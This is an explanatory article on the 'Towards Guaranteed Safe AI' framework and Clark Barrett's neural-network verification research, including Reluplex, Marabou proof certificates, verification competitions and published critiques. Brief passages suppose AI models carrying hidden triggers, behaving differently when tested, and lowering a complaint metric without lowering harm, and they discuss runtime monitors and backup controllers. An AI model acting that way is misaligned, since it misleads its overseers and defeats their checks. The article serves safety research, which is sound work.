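# Clark Barrett and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

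## Who wrote the paper, and what was Clark Barrett's part in it?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett. It gave the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) to a family of approaches that aim to equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that the system causes a specified harm. The paper's framework has three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions may affect the world), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (a procedure that proves or bounds how well the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model). Barrett has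 spent his career working on verification tools.

### Why testing falls short

Developers today judge the safety of an AI system mostly by testing it. They run it on many inputs, hire people to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), and then train the system to correct the faults they find. Testing can show that a fault exists, but it can't rule out faults on untried inputs, and a modern AI system accepts far too many inputs to try them all.

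That gap matters more if the untried inputs differ from the tried ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues give reasons to expect that they will. A model may contain a hidden trigger, a phrase or pattern that sets off behaviour no tester has seen, and testers would have to guess the trigger to find it. Conditions after release may differ from those of the test, and a capable system may behave differently when it is being tested. Nora Ammann, who coordinated the paper with Ben Goldhaber, added in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a powerful system is likely to change the world it enters, and so to create situations that no earlier test could have prepared for. In the same interview, Goldhaber called evaluations "very valuable", but he also wants a theory of why a system is safe.

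"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" uses civil engineering as its model for such a theory. Ammann says that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now put the chance that a particular bridge will collapse in the next decade below one in a million, as long as its load stays under a stated limit. They can do this because they have a theory of materials and forces. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do, so the comparison sets a standard but doesn't show that AI can meet it.

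### Proof in place of tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every allowed input. A very small neural network can show how this differs from testing. Most of the networks in this section consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The example network has one input x, two ReLUs and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The property to prove is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

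A tester would try some values of x and find no violation. A proof needs two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second ReLU gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every permitted input, so the requirement holds for all of them, including the infinitely many that no tester would reach.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver automates this kind of reasoning by deciding whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be true. To prove a requirement, the user enters its opposite, here that x lies between −1 and 1 and y is at least 1.5. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies values that make the formula true, which serve as a counterexample. One engine inside the solver handles the formula's true-or-false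 structure and divides the problem into cases, while a second checks whether the arithmetic in each case is consistent.

The solver is a large program that may have bugs, so its answers need to be checked. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by running the network on the counterexample. An "unsatisfiable" answer needs a proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check. In the example, the certificate would list the two cases and the inequalities that contradict each other in each. In the first case, y equals x, x is at most 1, and y is at least 1.5, which add up to the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.5. Finding the right inequalities can take a long search, but checking them takes only a little arithmetic. The GS AI framework depends on this difference because it lets people accept a proof from a source they do not trust, including an AI system, as long as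 they trust the checker.

### How seventeen authors came to write one paper

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Four of the paper's future authors talked there and saw that their separate research agendas were alike. Goldhaber, who worked at the research organisation FAR.AI, named Dalrymple, Tegmark and Bengio among them. Goldhaber and Ammann then set out to make the shared idea explicit, with workshops along the way. According to FAR.AI's page, one of these, the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, took place in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. The first version of the paper appeared three weeks later, on 10 May, followed by a second on 17 May and a third on 8 July.

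"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" largely groups existing proposals together. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in 2023 for AI systems with provable safety properties. Bengio had sketched a cautious AI that would work like a scientist, Sanjit Seshia had a programme of "verified AI" at Berkeley, and Dalrymple had a plan that became the basis of a British government research programme. The paper does not claim that its three-part architecture is new. It adds a common vocabulary and a case for pursuing the approach. Ammann described its authors as holding differing views on how to build guaranteed safe AI.

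"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists Dalrymple and Skalse as leading the drafting, six others as core authors, and Barrett as a contributing author, thirteenth of seventeen names. His signature shows that he supports the position paper, but its signatories disagree on the details, so the signature is not grounds for attributing any particular claim to him. His own research is better evidence of what he brought to the project.

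### From logic solvers to neural networks

Barrett earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2003, taught at New York University's Courant Institute and returned to Stanford in 2016. Stanford's *Clark Barrett* page lists him as director of the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning and co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Automated reasoning is the study of how to make computers carry out logical deduction, and Barrett became known for his work on one part of it, SMT solving. He won the Computer Aided Verification conference's award in 2021 and 2024.

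Barrett's work took him into AI with *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents an algorithm for proving properties of trained networks with hundreds of ReLUs, too many to check case by case. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it gives 0). Once the state of every ReLU is known, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard procedure from the 1940s, solves those quickly. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. The researchers also proved the general problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

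Reluplex, named after "ReLU" and "simplex", delays the splitting as long as possible. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then fixes one fault at a time, first variables outside their permitted range, then ReLUs whose input and output are still inconsistent.

For example, suppose the query is whether the small network above gives an output between 0.5 and 1 for some input between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at 0, which is too low for the output, so Reluplex raises the output to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, so the first ReLU must now give 0.5. Its incoming number is still 0, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 too. The incoming number equals x, so x also becomes 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0. All the constraints now hold, so the answer is "satisfiable"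 with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to split into cases.

If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits its active and inactive states into separate problems. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs. Reluplex also tightens the known range of each variable throughout the search. If the range shows that a ReLU's input cannot be negative, the ReLU must be active and needs no split. In the experiments, splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often left no need to split on the others.

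### The collision-avoidance networks

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, uncomfortably large for certified avionics, and had tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Five inputs described the distance, angle, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs scored the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad output for inputs that were not simulated.

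Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit on each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Two general SMT solvers solved two each. Two others, including CVC4, which Barrett had helped to build, solved none.

The researchers then checked ten safety-related properties. They proved on all 42 relevant networks that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and slower intruders, on 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, but the verifier ran out of time on four others. A third property failed on 35 of the 36 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The verifier could only check the networks against the property as written,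 and the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable and the property stricter than it needed to be.

These proofs cover only the scores a network outputs. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would also require a mathematical model of how aircraft move, how good the sensors are and whether anyone follows the advice. In GS AI terms, Reluplex is a verifier with a narrow specification and almost no world model.

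### Checking the verifier

For speed, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct answers. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, handles many more kinds of network, and Barrett, Katz and others have extended it to produce proof certificates.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Barrett and his co-authors ran the extended Marabou on 180 queries about the collision-avoidance networks. For each "unsatisfiable" answer, Marabou recorded a tree. Each branching represents a split on a ReLU, and each end point holds multipliers meant to combine the inequalities into a contradiction, such as the 0 ≥ 0.5 above. A simple separate program then checked the trees and rejected 77 end points whose multipliers did not produce a contradiction. The researchers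 concluded that Marabou's answers were still correct and that only parts of the proofs were faulty, which nobody would have noticed without a checker.

Checkers can have bugs too, so the next step was to verify the checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a verified checker for Marabou's proof trees, built in Imandra, a system in which programmers can prove theorems about their own code. However, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the tool's features. The certificates can also become enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

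This line of work is closest to what GS AI requires of a verifier, because the verifier must produce a certificate that outsiders can audit, not just a verdict.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

The best measure is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which research groups run their tools on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 25 sets of benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen tools and 3,618 queries. Barrett, Katz and Haoze Wu entered Marabou in the 2024 competition (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024), but it is not among the 2026 tools.

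The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, works differently from Reluplex. It passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer and splits only where the resulting range is too wide. In the small example, each ReLU gives at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. That bound is true but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound to 1, which completes the proof. Graphics processors can do this for thousands of cases at once.

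The networks in the 2026 benchmarks range from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 138 million. The collision-avoidance networks of 2017, with about 13,000 each, are still in use. The largest network is VGGNet-16, an image classifier that the organisers entered but no tool fully verified. Some of its 18 queries allow a change to a single pixel. One benchmark is devoted to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its two networks have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their proposers judged anything larger too hard. The biggest language models of published size have around a trillion parameters.

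Besides size, another difficulty is writing the property to be checked as a formula. This is easy for many of the queries, which are about whether a slight change to an image can alter its label, but nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer will not help someone to do harm".

The competition also shows why certificates matter. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run. But they generally do not know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly declares a property proved, the error may go undetected unless a rival finds a counterexample. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Independent checks of each proof become even more valuable if AI systems write the verifiers.

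### Verifying what an AI produces

In an abstract for Duke University's Systems and Networking Seminar, Andrew Wu of Amherst College distinguishes direct verification, which proves something about the network itself, from output verification, which checks what the network has produced. Marabou does direct verification. Output verification avoids the problem of network size, because its difficulty depends on the output and not on how many parameters the network has.

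Computer code is the natural place to start applying the GS AI framework, and much of Barrett's recent work is there. Clover, a 2024 system whose name stands for closed-loop verifiable code generation, has a language model produce a program, a plain-language description of it, and formal annotations that state what the program must do. Clover then checks whether all three agree, using a conventional program verifier to compare the code with the annotations. Agreement is evidence that the program does what its author meant, though a misunderstanding shared by all three would go undetected. Clover thus serves two parts of the framework, the specification and the verifier. The remaining part, the world model, is easy for code because the rules of the programming language already define exactly what a program will do, while a power grid or a hospital has no such set of rules.

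Barrett also sits on the steering committee of CSLib, a shared library of computer science written in the proof language Lean. Later projects can use the definitions and theorems in such a library to write their own specifications and proofs.

Barrett has presented this research as a contribution to AI safety since before the GS AI paper. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, "When AR met AI" (Barrett (2023), in *Keynote*), he promises to survey how automated reasoning can make AI systems safer, with robustness, explainability and AI-generated code as the applications. On 13 November 2025 he gave a talk called "When AI met AR" in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series for researchers in the field. Lummis (2025), in *GSAI Seminar November 2025*, recommends the Clover paper as reading, along with one that uses machine learning to improve reasoning, through solvers that learn from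 sets of related problems. In the abstract of the 2025 talk, Barrett proposes to explore how the two fields "can be used together to help address AI Safety". That is a more modest aim than a quantitative guarantee, and the abstract mentions neither world models nor the rest of the three-part framework.

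## How would a world model, a specification and a verifier yield a guarantee?

In the GS AI framework, an AI system proposes an action or a plan, and a verifier checks it. The verifier uses the world model to work out what the proposal could lead to, and compares the result with the safety specification. The proposal goes ahead only if the verifier finds that the risk is low enough. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann called the three components together a "verification gate". The gate works regardless of how the AI was built, even if nobody understands its inner workings. A verifier can also examine the AI's policy, its general rule for choosing actions, before deployment.

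### The definition

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a GS AI system (Definition 3.1) as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a specification and a verifier produce together. The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.
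- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything the real world can do and possibly more.

A plan that is safe in an over-approximate model is also safe in reality, because the possibilities the verifier has checked include everything that can actually happen.

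An appendix (Definition B.1) puts this into mathematics. An imaginary delivery robot in a hospital corridor can illustrate the symbols:

- The policy π takes the robot's observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- The world model m takes the state of the corridor and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. In symbols, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where S, A and O are the possible states, actions and observations, Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of".
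- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the robot, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability of a collision during one run.
- The verifier V computes ψ(π, m), or a range of values that contains it.
- The permissible set contains the acceptable results, here every probability from 0 to 0.1.

The robot counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies within the permissible set. The definition also allows a verifier that never finishes but keeps improving its estimate. In that case, the condition as printed makes the range of values grow over time. The range should shrink as the estimate improves, so the symbol is probably reversed.

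### Why the world model returns a set

If the model returned a single distribution, its builders would need a probability for everything, including what a visitor in the corridor will do next, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the framework handles it by listing the possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

Suppose that the chance of a collision on the next step is 0.00002 if the visitor stands still and 0.0001 if she steps towards the robot. The model then returns both distributions, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds under either, so the higher probability must meet it. Using the worst case avoids having to know how often visitors step forward, which an average would require. In *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) adds a mathematical reason not to average,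 which is that some ranges of possibilities have no natural probability measure.

Sets also keep the model readable. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI. A list of things a person might do is much simpler, but it makes the robot more cautious. If the list includes every imaginable movement, the robot may never be allowed to move.

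Reluplex's proofs covered only a network's outputs, but with a world model the specification can also refer to outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide. Dalrymple similarly says that a rule about inputs and outputs can require that a slight change to an image doesn't change its label, but can't define any kind of physical safety.

### Three scales

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales have different lengths, so level 4 on one scale is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

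| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
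| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts humans have audited | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
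| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | Level 6 plus a search aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7 plus a known limit on the error after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

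Only the verifier scale has a stated threshold. For the world model and specification scales, charts sort whole research agendas into those that belong to GS AI, may belong or do not belong. The definition of GS AI rules out level 0 on all three scales.

### Building the world model

Engineers can write a world model by hand if they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs, programs that include random choices. Experts can read and correct such a program. The resulting world model would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly they audit it.

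Another option is to learn the model from data using the Bayesian approach that Bengio favours, which keeps many theories and weights each by how well it fits. In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of this approach gave an example of the error it is meant to prevent, in which a network that should distinguish types of tank learns to distinguish night from day. If a learner kept both theories, they would conflict when a familiar tank was photographed at an unfamiliar hour, and the learner could report that it was unsure.

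Level 4 is far more ambitious because it requires a proof that the model agrees with fundamental physics. Even perfect physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. One system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple aimed his programme at levels 2 to 4.

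The model also needs to predict only what the specification depends on, and only for the range of things the AI may do. In an example from the same forum discussion, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate.

### Writing the specification

Much AI research describes good behaviour with a reward function, a score that the system tries to maximise. A safety specification can take that form only if the score has an upper limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then gain nothing by optimising further. A specification can also express things that reward functions usually cannot, such as what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

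Level 3 is routine in control engineering, where a typical rule is that a drone must stay inside a safe region. At level 4, the rule might be "never touch a person", with "person" defined by a neural network's output. The logic is exact, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the network recognises people. Sometimes a rule about the whole system avoids this problem. For example, engineers can require a car to keep its distance from every object without writing a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian.

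Open-ended tasks are harder. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people will do with the advice. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

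### What the verifier can promise

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees, but Definition 3.1 also allows asymptotic guarantees. These mean only that the estimate will approach the right answer as computing time grows without limit. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 provide only asymptotic guarantees. Dalrymple treats levels 7 to 9 as qualifying for GS AI and level 6 as a step towards it. His version of level 7 adds a search for the worst case among the possibilities that have no probabilities. A system can therefore count as GS AI without a strong guarantee, so anyone relying on one needs to know which level its verifier reached.

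The difference matters because computing time is limited. After a day's work, an asymptotic verifier may estimate the risk of a collision at 0.01 without bounding the error in that estimate. A level 8 verifier can bound the error. Suppose it simulates 100,000 independent runs in a model that assigns a single probability to each event. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the share of runs with a collision differs from the model's collision probability by more than 0.01 is below one in 100 million.

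A level 9 verifier proves an upper bound on the probability of failure in the model, and the bound is 0 if the verifier can show that failure is impossible there. Level 10 adds a proof that people can read, but the paper considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because a short program can check them, as with Marabou's certificates.

Finding the proof takes the most work, and dividing it among the system's components can reduce that work. For the corridor robot, one proof might show that the sensors report anyone within five metres, and another that the controller stops the robot after such a report. Together they show that the robot stops for anyone within five metres. Dividing the proof is difficult if a component has no formal specification of its own, so Seshia and colleagues have proposed ways to infer the missing requirements automatically.

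Dalrymple and colleagues also want AI to search for proofs. They suggest an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the world and have no direct way to act on it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

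### A definition of harm

Many specifications will need to refer to harm, and Appendix A of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a definition based on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on others. One can find out what would have happened otherwise by changing a variable and recalculating everything that depends on it.

The appendix adds two things to the usual causal model. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is. There is also a default utility, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An event causes harm if it meets both of these conditions:

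1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The event caused that outcome, and an alternative event would have led to a better one.

Suppose a visitor in the corridor has a default utility of 0.8, and the robot turns left and bruises her, which lowers her utility to 0.5. If it had stopped, she would have stayed at 0.8, so the turn caused harm. If the robot merely fails to bring her a coffee that would have raised her utility to 0.9, it has done no harm, because 0.8 is not below the default. If a falling shelf would have bruised her just as badly whatever the robot did, her utility is below the default, but the robot did not cause the harm.

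The definition depends heavily on the default, which someone has to choose for each context. The appendix also simplifies causation. If two robots strike the visitor at the same time and either blow would have caused the bruise, then under the simple test neither robot caused it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated. They call their account of harm a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model, with all the later effects of an event, is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

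Dalrymple gives a more specific version for his programme, which limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. That settles which alternative to compare with, but it suits some systems better than others, because doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice for a controller already steering a car.

### Monitoring, backup and short runs

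A proof that relies on a world model no longer provides a guarantee when the world departs from the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes monitoring the system while it runs and comparing its observations with the model's predictions. If they diverge, the main AI should be removed from control.

Switching off the AI system may not be safe, as with a car on a motorway, so another controller has to take over. Dalrymple describes a backup policy that performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees in more situations. In the paper's self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. It might not get the passengers to their destination, but it should bring the car to a safe stop. This works only if the monitor detects the problem early enough for the backup to act.

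Dalrymple would also run a fast verifier during operation. It would check the system's current situation, which can be much easier than proving in advance that every possible situation is safe. If it could not verify the main policy's next move, the backup would take over.

The third support is a time limit. The operators approve the system for a fixed period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless they can verify it again. A shorter period leaves fewer possible futures to check, so the proof is easier to find.

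### A worked example

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the corridor robot makes a run of 1,000 steps. The verifier has proved that the model allows a collision chance of at most 0.0001 on each step, whatever has happened so far and whatever the people nearby do. The robot then has at least a 0.9999 chance of getting through each step safely, and at least a 0.9999^1000 chance of getting through them all. The probability of a collision during the run is at most

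1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095.

The limit is 0.1, so the robot passes.

That bound depends on the model being correct. Suppose the model has a chance of up to 0.00001 of being wrong at each step, a tenth of the collision rate, for instance because a visitor moves faster than it allows. Over the whole run, the chance of at least one such error is at most 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 0.010. A cautious operator assumes that any error could lead to a collision and adds the two figures. The bound for the real world is then about 0.105, so the robot no longer meets the limit.

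Shortening the run to 900 steps would bring the total risk back to about 0.095. Dividing the 1,000 steps into ten runs of 100 would not help by itself, because the risks of the ten runs add up to about the same total. The pauses between runs help only if the operators use them to check the model against the robot's observations and correct it.

The figure of 0.00001 is a claim about the real world, so it needs evidence and cannot come from a proof about the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn world models suited to formal analysis. It cites earlier research in which agents learned models with a measurable abstraction error, the gap between a simplified model and the environment it represents. Such measurements could help to establish the figure, at least for conditions like those in which the researchers made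 them.

### Two applications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists eight possible applications, including self-driving cars, household robots and stabilising the climate. Code translation is among the easiest. A language model translates a program from, say, C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one in all relevant respects and to be free of listed types of security flaw. The world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

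Researchers have solved simple cases, but the general problem remains difficult because the two programs may have very different structures. The two halves of the specification can also conflict. If the old program has a security flaw, a faithful translation would reproduce it, so someone has to state where the new program should behave differently.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is much harder. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those with beneficial uses. Without the second requirement, a system could meet the specification by refusing every order. The world model has to describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and biologists have no complete theory of this relationship. Some sequences have both beneficial and dangerous uses, so whether to accept an order may depend on who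 placed it.

The paper also mentions a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier only has to prove that the machine will not make them, which requires almost no biology. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

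## Can such guarantees hold in the real world?

In August 2024, three months after the first version of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, Andrew Dickson argued in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" that researchers are unlikely to obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world any time soon. That October, Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. He supports research on GS AI but had turned down an offer to co-author the paper.

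Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She speaks for herself, not her co-authors, and claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

### Proofs about a model

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars can verify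 parts of the onboard software, but they do not offer a proof that the car will not crash.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that every model has flaws. She proposes using sound over-approximations, models that cover every possible outcome without predicting which will occur. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, which Dickson considers unobtainable for most AI threats.

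This deals with the demand for precision, but someone still has to show that the limit of 50 degrees is right. In one of Ammann's own examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody certified how large the error could be. A safety guarantee needs a model that is known to be sound as well as useful.

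Hatfield-Dodds says of the whole three-part framework that "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Its builders must still convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time listing threats and arguing about each one directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that under GS AI they are at least written down for others to inspect. That is a real advantage, although a written assumption can still be false. A hospital can measure whether visitors ever move faster than 2 metres per second, but it can't measure whether a set of tests covered everything that matters.

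Dickson also points out that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether her machine matches the one described in the proof or has hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a certificate to a particular system. She accepts that these work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware, so inspectors would still need to check it.

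### When a sound model becomes too loose

A model that allows everything is sound but useless. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative.

Suppose the hospital robot needs one second to stop and travels up to 1 metre in that time. If the model assumes visitors walk at up to 2 metres per second, the robot must start braking whenever anyone comes within 3 metres. If the model also allows for someone sprinting at 10 metres per second, the distance grows to 11 metres. The robot's sensors reach only 5 metres, so it can never establish that the way is clear, and the verifier will approve only a robot that stands still. Whether a useful model exists therefore depends on the setting, such as whether the hospital can keep people from running.

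The bounds can also get looser during the calculation, as they do when α,β-CROWN passes ranges of values through a network. Splitting the ranges tightens the bounds, but dividing just ten inputs into ten pieces each produces 10 billion combinations.

In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a project list by Omohundro and Goldhaber, a participant objected that such bounds would become meaningless for a language model with 405 billion parameters. Omohundro conceded that bounding large networks may not be fruitful. Like Barrett in his recent work, he would instead verify what the AI produces, such as a program or a simple controller.

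One of the projects on the list is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would achieve it. To win, the other side needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then withstand expert attempts to pick it during 2027. Even a lock was difficult to specify, because the participants had to ask what counts as picking. One of them imagined an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. The person who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The lack of projects shows how little work has gone into physical systems, but it doesn't show that the lock is impossible.

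### Biology, harm and the human mind

Dickson argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people, he says, would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about 10^18 times as much simulated cell time, even if human cells were equally simple. Researchers also can't collect the data needed to start such a simulation. A Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

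Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a much narrower property. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model only whether the pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. Because the test over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

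This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but it covers only infection. Dickson mentions another route to harm, using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a cell. A toxin also need not behave like a virus. Predicting which proteins could let a virus in is hard too, and Ammann says her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

In response to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal, Hatfield-Dodds argued that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper, a verified component between the AI and the synthesiser, would refuse everything else. Engineers could plausibly verify that the gatekeeper follows the list. But the board would have to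 make the biological judgements, and a laboratory that studies new sequences would have to wait for its approval. Hatfield-Dodds had anticipated this problem when he challenged supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. Ammann does not consider GS AI promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other fields with a solid scientific basis. She also wants to use it to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of that.

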